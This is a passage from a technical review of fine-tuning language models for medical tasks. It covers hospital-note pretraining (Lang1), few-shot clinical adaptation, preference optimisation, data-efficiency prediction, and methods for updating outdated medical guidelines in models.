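A curve may be steep only because the model learned to answer "yes" or "no" instead of writing a paragraph, and not because it already knew the medicine. The shape also depends heavily on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 30 tasks from medicine, law and other fields, with 50 to 5,000 examples of each. Some scores rose almost at once, while others barely moved until the training set reached a certain size and then climbed sharply. The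 model's score on a task before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how fast it would improve.

### Lang1 and a hospital's own notes

Hospital notes differ from published medical text, and training on them can make a small model competitive with larger ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reported in 2023 that models with 345 million weights, trained on clinical text and then fine-tuned, clearly beat larger general-purpose models that were only prompted, even when labelled data were limited.

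*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that, after fine-tuning, models pretrained on clinical text matched or beat much larger models trained on general text.

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale at NYU Langone Health in New York. They trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch. The training text combined 627 billion tokens from the internet with 80 billion from the hospital's records, which covered 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023. The main version has one billion weights and took about 30 days to train on 64 processors, which would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices.

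The researchers then fine-tuned Lang1 to make five predictions that matter for running a hospital. From a discharge note, the model predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days (about 11% do). From an admission note, it predicts whether the patient will die in hospital (about 2% do), how long the stay will last, how much chronic illness the patient has, and whether the insurer will refuse to pay. The main test notes all date from 2024, later than any of the training text. This is a stricter test than using random notes held back from the same years, because medicine and record-keeping change over time.

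| Model | Weights | Adaptation | Mean AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | LoRA | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None (zero-shot) | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | None (zero-shot) | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

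The comparison with Llama 3.2 is the most informative because the two models are about the same size and were trained on the same labelled notes, so Lang1's lead of 12.8 points must come largely from its earlier training. GPT-4o's score is probably a little too low. The researchers couldn't read its probabilities directly, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting the answers, which leaves many patients with tied scores.

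Zero-shot results were weak except for predicting death in hospital. DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% on that task without fine-tuning, only 1.7 points below Lang1, but no more than 71.1% on any other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models have already learned the signs of approaching death because published papers and case reports describe them at length. Public text contains much less about which claims an insurer will refuse.

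Pretraining on hospital notes was not enough for Lang1 to make these predictions. Throughout pretraining, its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose, but its zero-shot AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below the 50% expected from guessing. General training in following instructions didn't help either. Pretraining on the notes did make later fine-tuning more efficient. On readmission, Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1 with Bio-Medical-Llama, a version of Llama 3.2 further trained on biomedical text, fine-tuning both on between 100 and 362,259 labelled notes. Lang1 scored higher at every size, with the largest gap, 17.9 points, at 100 examples.

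That figure probably overstates the value of hospital notes in general. Lang1's training data came from the same hospital and included the notes that the researchers later labelled for fine-tuning, so it already contained the local abbreviations and layout. A model trained on another hospital's notes might have had a smaller lead.

Fine-tuning Lang1 on one task often improved its predictions on others. Training on readmission alone improved its predictions on all four other tasks. Training it to predict deaths also helped it predict length of stay, but the reverse was not true. A single version fine-tuned on all five tasks scored only 0.4 points lower on average than five versions each fine-tuned on one task. The gap was 3.4 points for Bio-Medical-Llama and 10.4 points for Llama 3.2.

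The researchers also tested the models on readmission records from another hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lang1 did only 1.2 points better there after fine-tuning on Boston patients than after fine-tuning on New York patients. Llama 3.2 did 2.5 points better after fine-tuning on the New York patients, probably because that training set was about ten times as large. A hospital with few labeled records may therefore get better results by fine-tuning on a large set from elsewhere, at least when both are American teaching hospitals that write notes in English.

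Several features of the study limit how well its results apply to today's general-purpose models. The ones it tested date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much more capable. The 70-billion-weight model was fine-tuned with LoRA, while Lang1 was fully fine-tuned, which may account for part of the gap between them. Every model was also fine-tuned on only the first 512 tokens of each note. Discharge notes average about 1,000 words, so this left out more than half of a typical one. Using full-length notes made no significant difference in zero-shot tests, but a large model might still learn more from them during fine-tuning.

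Size made little difference among the hospital's own models. The seven-billion-parameter version of Lang1 did only marginally better than the one-billion version, which did only slightly better than NYUTron, the hospital's 2023 model with 109 million parameters. But NYUTron needs a separate copy for each task, so Lang1's main practical advantage is that one model can do all five tasks.

### From one labelled case to a thousand

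Lang1's curve starts at 100 cases, which is more than many clinics have for a rare outcome. In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested smaller amounts of data. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose model, on several million examples from the records of the same Boston hospital. They then fine-tuned both the resulting model, EHR-R1, and the original Qwen3 on data from 1 to 128 patients at Stanford Medicine in California. The 14 tasks included predicting readmission, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses.

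With 128 examples, EHR-R1 reached a mean AUROC of 74.7%, against 60.0% for Qwen3. Below 16 examples the gap was modest, presumably because neither model could learn much from so few patients. Above that, it widened for laboratory results and for outcomes such as readmission. For new diagnoses, however, Qwen3 began to catch up after about 16 examples, the point at which EHR-R1 predicted new high blood pressure with an AUROC of 65.9%, against 51.1% for Qwen3. Liao and colleagues attribute this to general text covering diagnosis thoroughly, so that a general-purpose model needs only some examples to apply what it has already learned. This fits the finding on deaths at NYU.

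However, EHR-R1's Boston training included labelled examples of readmission, length of stay and transfer to intensive care, which were also among the Stanford tasks. Its lead on those tasks therefore reflects both familiarity with patient records and earlier practice at the same kind of prediction.

The effect of earlier training is even clearer in radiology. A chest X-ray report usually has a long findings section and a short summary called the impression. In *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the impression from the findings, using 5 to 1,000 reports from Indiana. They compared general-purpose models, clinical models trained mainly on hospital notes from Florida, and copies of the clinical models trained further on 13 million tokens of chest X-ray reports from Boston.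 They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the radiologist's wording appears in the same order.

After five examples, the smallest clinical model scored 0.10 without the extra radiology training and 0.47 with it. Without it, the model needed about 200 examples before its score rose substantially, from 0.17 to 0.34, though larger models needed fewer. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, and with all the training reports the two versions scored 0.50 and 0.53.

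Five examples were enough because the model had already seen the task in another form. Each Boston report in the extra training consisted of the findings followed by the impression, with stretches of text removed for the model to fill in. Each report was therefore in effect a worked example of a summary, although nobody had labelled it for that purpose. Lyu and colleagues also used the same training settings for every size of training set, so the very low scores without the extra training may partly reflect that the smallest sets changed the weights too little.

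With all the available data, increasing the model's size helped more than radiology training. Increasing the clinical model from 0.2 billion to 3 billion weights raised its score from 0.50 to 0.62, while radiology training added 0.02 to the larger model's score. Lyu and colleagues also used RadGraph F1, which measures how closely the findings in a generated text, and the relations between them, match those in the radiologist's text. On this measure, the largest clinical model scored slightly lower than a general-purpose model of the same size (54.3% against 55.0%), but radiology training raised its score to 56.6%.

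Training on related tasks can help a model more than further training on a large amount of medical text. Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, tested how well two models found items such as drugs, symptoms and housing problems in patient notes. They compared Llama 3.1 with GatorTronLlama, the same model after further training on over 100 billion words of clinical text. After fine-tuning on full training sets, the two had nearly identical average F1 scores of 89.6% and 89.8%.

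The researchers then fine-tuned the models on three collections of notes and tested them on a fourth. This earlier fine-tuning raised GatorTronLlama's F1 from 1.6% to 36.0% with no examples from the fourth collection. F1 rose to 73.5% with five examples and 78.1% with twenty. With about 20% of the fourth collection's training data, models that had the earlier fine-tuning came within half a point of full training. Llama 3.1 gained about as much from the earlier fine-tuning as GatorTronLlama did, so the 100 billion words of clinical text had added little for this task.

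### MedGemma's four fine-tuning demonstrations

Google fine-tuned MedGemma on four tasks to show how developers might adapt it. The 4-billion-parameter model did the three image tasks, and the 27-billion-parameter model did the fourth, answering questions about medical records. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives scores before and after fine-tuning, but no learning curves.

| Task | Was the collection new to MedGemma? | Measure | Before | After |
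|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports | No | RadGraph F1 | 29.5% | 30.3% |
| Finding a collapsed lung on an X-ray | Yes | F1 | 59.7% | 71.5% |
| Identifying types of tissue | Yes | Weighted F1 | 32.8% | 94.5% |
| Answering questions about synthetic records | Yes | Accuracy | 86.3% | 93.6% |

Fine-tuning barely improved MedGemma's report writing because the model had already trained on X-rays and reports from the same collection and had little left to learn from the data. The two scores also come from different versions of the model. The 29.5% is from an early version that still wrote in the style of those reports, whereas Google fine-tuned the finished version, whose style had drifted back towards Gemma 3's. Some of the fine-tuning therefore only restored the earlier style.

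The tissue result is harder to explain, since MedGemma had trained on 32.5 million patches of tissue slides and still did badly at first. It may already have been able to tell the tissues apart but not match them to the names used in this collection. Google's tests of MedSigLIP, the part of MedGemma that processes images, support this. A simple classifier trained on MedSigLIP's output distinguished 16 types of tissue with an AUROC of 97.2%, although the images came from a different source. MedGemma also needed only one pass through the new training images, which fits this explanation.

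Alternatively, the training set may have been large enough to teach the task on its own. The collection, CRC100k, has 100,000 images, and Google held out a tenth of them to choose the training settings. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on the same images would have shown how much MedGemma's medical training contributed, but Google reports no such test. The improvement therefore shows that fine-tuning can greatly improve a poor initial score when there are tens of thousands of labelled images, but a pathology department with 200 can't count on the same result.

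For the questions about records, Google trained MedGemma on 10,437 examples from only 42 simulated patients. A program generated the questions from 42 templates developed with clinicians, and the test used the same templates on 19 other simulated patients. MedGemma's error rate fell from 13.7% to 6.4%, with the largest improvement on questions that required combining several entries. None of the records contained free-text notes, which are often the hardest part of a real record to search. The collapsed-lung task also used thousands of images, so none of the four demonstrations tests adaptation from a few dozen cases.

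### Textbook material or patient cases

The kind of training example can matter as much as the number. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* compares the two main kinds of medical training material while keeping the number of tokens the same. The researchers fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on textbook material, on patient cases, or on one of three mixtures. The textbook material explained diseases and drugs without mentioning any patient. The cases came from exam questions and real hospital records. The researchers cut off the records at admission, during the stay or at discharge, so that the model saw only what the doctors knew at the time.

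Whether the models trained on textbooks or cases made little difference on questions of medical knowledge. Qwen scored 76.9% on one set of these questions after textbook training and 76.7% after training on cases. Training on cases worked much better for tasks based on hospital records. When asked where a patient would go after discharge, such as home or to a nursing facility, Qwen was right 26% of the time after textbook training and 52% after training on cases. The figures for Llama were 31% and 57%. Qwen's score for naming the main diagnosis was 76% after textbook training and 83% after training on cases.

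Whether a seven-point difference means anything depends on the number of patients. Suppose a model is right about 85 of 100 patients. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, is

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.85 \pm 0.07$$

or roughly 78% to 92%. A hospital that requires 80% accuracy couldn't be confident that this model meets the requirement. With 1,000 patients, the interval would shrink to about 83% to 87%. It is much wider for rare conditions, because only the patients who have the condition count towards recall. If 10 of the 100 patients have a cancer and the model finds 9, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

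The accuracies on the hospital-record tasks are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 patients per task. If so, Qwen's seven-point gain in diagnosis could easily be chance. Both models gained 26 points on discharge, which is far too much to be chance.

Those gains still exaggerate the general advantage of cases, because the training cases and the test came from the same hospital database and involved similar tasks. The differences were smaller on exam questions about described patients, which are a fairer comparison. On the more clinical parts of the US licensing exam, Qwen scored half a point higher after training on cases than after training on textbooks, and Llama scored three points higher. The models also did best when the questions ran in the same direction as their training, either from disease to symptoms or from symptoms to disease. Qwen was better at listing the symptoms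 of a disease after textbook training (64.7% against 57.7%) and better at naming the disease from typical symptoms after training on cases (35.1% against 30.2%).

Developers can also combine textbook material with real cases. Qwen trained on three parts textbook material to one part cases matched or slightly exceeded the cases-only version on diagnosis and discharge, but did worse at choosing medication. A modest number of real cases may therefore be enough for some hospital tasks, which is useful because patient records are much harder to obtain than textbooks.

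### Adding wrong answers to the training data

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the answer it should give. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it a worse answer to the same prompt. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, DPO lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\Phi(y^+ \mid x)}{P_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\Phi(y^- \mid x)}{P_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

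$P_0$ is the probability the model assigned to an answer before this stage, and $P_\Phi$ is the probability it assigns now. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\beta$, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the second answer helps. They gave two models supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO to the best version of each. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

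| Task | Training examples | Original | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | 300 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Doctor or assistant should reply (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Patient's message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

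Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which had a fixed rule that the patient must have both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO added nothing there, but it helped considerably in sorting patients' messages, where the criteria were less explicit. The other model, Mistral, also improved at deciding who should reply, but its F1 for urgency fell from 0.88 to 0.85 over the two stages. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as supervised fine-tuning.

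Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning teaches simple word associations, whereas DPO, which contrasts preferred and rejected answers, produces something closer to comprehension. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. In the message tasks, a message that isn't "urgent" can only be "non-urgent", so the rejected answer added no information and DPO's advantage must come from how it uses the examples. One physician labelled all the messages, so the models may partly have learned that physician's preferences.

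The summarisation result is the least reliable because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the models' attempts. Llama 2, an older model, wrote the rejected summaries. A model could therefore score higher by sounding more like GPT-4, even if its summaries were no more useful to doctors.

### Predicting how many examples a task needs

A learning curve shows how much labelled data would have been enough, but usually only after the rest has been labelled too. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition*, Dey, Powell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to find the effects of opioid use, such as withdrawal or a lost job, in Reddit posts. Its F1 score levelled off at about half of the training data and ended at 0.61, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o with three examples in the prompt. The test set had only 278 posts,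 so the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (0.43 to 0.62 for the fine-tuned model and 0.39 to 0.51 for GPT-4o). More training posts of the same kind would probably not have helped much, even though the model still missed about half of what the annotators had marked.

Je and Raffel's method estimates the learning curve from 32 labelled examples. It first runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and selects the 10% on which the model is least confident. People label 32 of these, and the method computes each one's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would move the model's weights. It then takes the median similarity between pairs of gradients. If the gradients are similar, training on each example helps with the others and the model should learn quickly, but if they conflict, it will probably need more data.

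From this similarity, a formula fitted on other tasks predicts the area $A$ under the learning curve. Both axes run from 0 to 1. The vertical axis is the share of the possible improvement achieved, and the horizontal axis is the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, up to 5,000. Je and Raffel approximate the curve as

$$f(x) = x^p, \qquad p = \frac{1-A}{A}$$

which has exactly the area $A$. If $A$ is 0.8, then $p$ is 0.25, and the model should achieve 90% of the possible improvement after about 270 examples. If $A$ is 0.5, it needs about 2,100.

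Across the 30 tasks, the predicted area was off by 0.086 on average. To reach 90% of the target performance, developers who followed the predictions would have labelled about 700 more examples than necessary and needed one extra round of training. Labelling all 5,000 examples at once would have meant about 2,600 unnecessary labels, while adding examples step by step would have avoided unnecessary labels but required five extra rounds. The formula must be refitted for each base model, though other developers can then reuse it.

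Jiang and colleagues point to perplexity as a simpler check for choosing between models. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Models with lower perplexity on the hospital's notes and the correct answers tended to do better after fine-tuning, especially when there were few labels. This can help a hospital pick a base model, but it doesn't show how many cases to label.

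Je and Raffel's predictions also assume that the model will approach human performance within 5,000 examples. On MedMCQA, a large set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Llama 3.1 was still below about 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples, and the predictions were less accurate. A hospital with a similarly broad task could label the recommended number of cases and still fall well short of its target.

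## Experiments in teaching a model new or changed medical facts

A model's weights may lack a fact that a clinical task needs, or contain an older version of it. For example, after the model was trained, a regulator may have approved a drug for younger patients, or a committee may have raised the recommended age for a vaccine. A hospital can fine-tune the model on the new fact, supply the fact in the prompt through retrieval, or try to edit that one fact in the weights. Changed facts are harder to handle because the weights already contain the old answer.

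### Outdated advice in the weights

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models choose old advice over new. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of guidelines that the same organisation issued on the same topic in different years. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 55% and 25%. The small MedGemma chose the current answer and the outdated answer each about two percentage points more often than Gemma 3 of the same size, so its medical training had hardly changed the balance between the two.

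Accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, and the decline began well before a model's training cutoff, with no sudden drop after it. The cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to which guidelines a model can recall accurately. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are better represented in training text because other documents have had longer to cite them. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found direct evidence of this by counting mentions of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical trials, in the open text collection behind the OLMo 2 model. The oldest reviews generally had the most mentions.

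Vladika and colleagues also tested eight models on 512 questions to which Cochrane's answer had changed. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence suggested a small benefit. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time, and two biomedical models were in the middle of that range. Guessing among the three possible answers (supported, refuted and not enough information) would have produced the outdated one about a third of the time. The result therefore mostly shows that the models did badly on these questions, and is weak evidence that they had memorised the old conclusions.

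Models also accept wrong advice that nobody has issued. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. In simulated patient cases, GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 40% of the invented advice. Because the researchers made up the outdated versions, old training text can't easily explain this result. GPT-4o probably tended to agree with any plausible recommendation, which would make it a poor check on a doctor's out-of-date plan.

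### Fine-tuning on real guideline changes

In *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), Stanford researchers tested whether OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services could correct such answers. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and had a language model write two questions about each, one direct and one about a patient.

One change concerned pitolisant, a drug for narcolepsy. The US regulator had approved it only for adults, then extended the approval to children aged six and over. The direct question is what the minimum age is, and the correct answer changed from 18 to 6. The patient question is whether pitolisant is an option for a seven-year-old with narcolepsy who has tolerated the usual treatments poorly, and the correct answer changed from no to yes. A model that has only learned to reply "6 years" to the first question may still get the second one wrong,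 because it has to apply the new limit to the child's age.

For each model, the researchers kept the direct questions that it answered with outdated advice and fine-tuned it on 50 of them. They then tested it on the matching patient questions, which it hadn't seen. They also taught the models new facts, some from recent news and some about invented people. The table gives each model's best accuracy during training.

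| Model | Guideline questions used in training | Patient questions | Reworded questions about news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 (two versions) | 16–26% | 16–22% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 37% on reworded questions about new facts and 19% on questions that required updated knowledge. The 19% average includes programming questions, on which the models did very badly. On the patient questions alone, the five models averaged about 32%, and OpenAI's three averaged 40%. The Gemini models failed to learn most of the questions they were trained on, which suggests a problem with the service or its default settings rather than difficulty learning medical facts. Some patient questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model could answer them correctly by guessing.

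Even so, the OpenAI models often repeated a new rule without applying it. GPT-4o learned to answer that the starting age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. But when the patient was a healthy 72-year-old woman, it still recommended the vaccine on the grounds that she was over 60.

The models could also apply a new fact too widely. After learning that the temperature at a Los Angeles baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, a model gave the same temperature for 8 September 2030. All the models in the study date from 2024, and the researchers mostly kept the services' default settings, so newer models or different settings might give better results. Still, the experiment shows that a hospital can't judge an update by asking the model the questions it trained on.

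### Why unknown facts are slow and risky to teach

Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know would encourage it to hallucinate, because it learns to give answers that its weights don't support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiment that made this idea influential. It used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and general-knowledge questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

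To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 generated by choosing tokens with some randomness. They sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Top answers | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
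| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The capital of Toledo District in Belize was "maybe known" because the model gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, with some prompts but answered Belmopan, the national capital, with others.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

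$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here accuracy is a percentage, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about four points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training set, though by less.

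The damage was much greater when every training example was unknown to the model. After early stopping, the model still correctly answered 96% of the "highly known" test questions, which it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through the training data, it correctly answered only 56% of them.

In *FineTuneBench*, OpenAI's models needed 10 to 20 passes through their training sets to memorise them. Stopping a medical model's training earlier would protect what it already knows but leave many of the new guidelines unlearned.

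Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and its accuracy didn't fall with further training, as it had before. Across all the test questions, it gave fewer right answers (36% instead of 43%) but far fewer wrong ones (22% instead of 57%). That trade-off would often be worthwhile in medicine, although the method doesn't teach the model the missing facts.

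The study tested one model on short-answer questions about general knowledge and counted any wrong answer as a sign of hallucination, so the exact numbers may not apply to advice about patients. But the best training set consisted of "maybe known" facts, which supports the view that fine-tuning is better at drawing out uncertain knowledge than at adding new knowledge.

### How many new facts LoRA can add

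Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, varied the number of new facts instead of their share. They tested the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 21,036 general-knowledge questions, and it always answered 2,732 of them correctly. They then used LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, to train separate copies on 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 facts that the model had never got right.

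Even this small correction could store the new facts. Every copy, including the one trained on 3,000 facts, could answer at least 98% of the questions it had trained on. But the model lost other knowledge. After training on just ten new facts, it never gave the right answer to 409 of the 2,732 questions it had always got right before. These losses didn't rise steadily with the number of facts. The model lost only 5 questions after training on a single new fact, but 392 after 50 facts and 314 after 100.

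The original Llama declined to answer about 15% of the questions, usually saying that it couldn't find or verify the information. After training on ten facts, it never declined. It also began to repeat "Alençon", the name of a French town, giving it 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers. With so few examples, the model had apparently learned to favour a particular answer as well as the facts.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ten rewordings of each question helped the model learn faster, and it recalled 99% of the 3,000 facts, but the rewordings often increased the loss of existing knowledge. Adding ten already-known facts for each new one reduced this loss in the largest experiment, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the same number of passes.

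Continued pretraining on many rewritten versions of a guideline might work better. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could use a fact to answer questions only if its wording had varied during pretraining. Pletenev and colleagues reworded short questions during fine-tuning, which is a much weaker version of the same idea. Small models have needed hundreds of exposures to learn an invented fact in pretraining, so a developer would probably have to produce a lot of text for each change and repeat the work at the next revision.

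### Models trained on scientific papers

If specialist training encourages hallucination, the effect might also appear in models already released. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models fine-tuned on scientific material with their general-purpose base models. The comparison didn't include clinical models. The paper's benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 topics from engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on every topic and then listed references for it.

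The scientific models were less reliable overall, but the differences were small. On one automatic measure of how many claims a survey paper supported, the scientific models typically scored 0.632 and the general-purpose models 0.667. With a gap this size, a random paragraph from a general-purpose model would score higher than one from a scientific model only about 54% of the time. The most consistent difference was in references, where all seven scientific models did worse than their base models at citing publications that exist.

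The scientific models also used slightly more assertive wording than their base models, while assigning lower probabilities to the words they produced. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had taught them the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. Two results make this explanation less convincing. On a six-point scale of assertiveness, the scientific models typically scored 4.87 and the base models 4.84, a difference few readers would notice. And in the three pairs with 14 billion weights or more, the scientific model assigned higher probabilities to its words than its base model did.

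A pilot study with human judges raises further doubts about the automatic scores. Two people with degrees in the relevant field judged whether each of 958 claims from two of the general-purpose models was factual, and they agreed on 72% of the claims. The measure based on survey papers matched their judgments 61% of the time, barely better than chance after adjusting for how common each label was. A second measure, based on web searches, reached 69%, but the judges had mostly relied on the same search results. The citation checker did much better, classifying 90% of 115 references correctly. The evidence that scientific models invent more references is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make more unsupported claims.

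*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models on findings from 100 reviews and gave them the studies the reviewers had used. Fine-tuning on medical knowledge reduced accuracy. Because the evidence was in the prompt, forgotten facts are unlikely to explain the drop. The training may have made the models worse at reading and weighing evidence.

### Retrieval and editing as alternatives

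Retrieval avoids changing the model's weights, but the model still has to use the retrieved document correctly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with 1,709 guideline revisions. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, so the models did not have to search for it. A language model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every important part of the revision. For example, an answer that said children could now take pitolisant but omitted the minimum age of six would recognise the change without including all of it.

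| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The last column is a strict standard, and an incomplete answer can still be safe. But two clinicians checked 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which were clinically wrong. Only 5.9% of Qwen3's answers kept the old advice. Most failures were of other kinds, such as leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. Telling Qwen3 to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with old advice to 4.3% but made no clear difference to how often it included the full revision.

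*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval directly with fine-tuning and editing. Editing tries to change a model's answer about one fact without changing its other answers. The researchers, most of whom work for a Chinese health technology company, again used the 4-billion-weight Qwen3. They found recommendations in current American cancer guidelines that the model rejected, and turned those recommendations into training questions. In the main test, the model had to work out the stage of the cancer in 1,992 cases from a US registry. A second test, HealthBench Professional, used questions from clinicians' real conversations with a chatbot to check whether the model had kept its wider medical ability.

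| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning on short-answer questions | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning on matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval with CARE | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
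| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Fine-tuning worked best when each training item presented several similar patients and one shared list of answers. The model had to match each patient to the right recommendation, which may have taught it to tell similar cases apart. This format also gave the best staging results with Llama 3.1 and with other sizes of Qwen3.

However, the staging test provides little direct evidence that the model learned changed facts. The old and new rules give different stages in only 2.5% of the cases, or about 50 patients. Accuracy on those cases rose from 56% to 62%, or about three more patients staged correctly. Most of the overall gain came from cases where both rules give the same stage, so the model may have become better at staging cancer in general.

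Both editing methods reduced the HealthBench score by more than half, and neither improved the model's reasoning about cancer stages. Short factual questions can make editing look easier than it is. Questions in ZsRE, a common general test of editing, average about 12 tokens, while *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tests edited medical facts in new scenarios that average over 100 tokens.

The poor results for retrieval are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues used the same small Qwen3 model and found that 80% of its answers were clinically correct when they supplied the right passage. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the search may have returned unhelpful passages, or the cancer guidelines may have distracted the model from unrelated questions. A hospital could avoid some of these problems by searching only when a question calls for it. Search does not guarantee a current answer with stronger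 systems either. When Guan and colleagues gave models tools for looking up medical information, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%.

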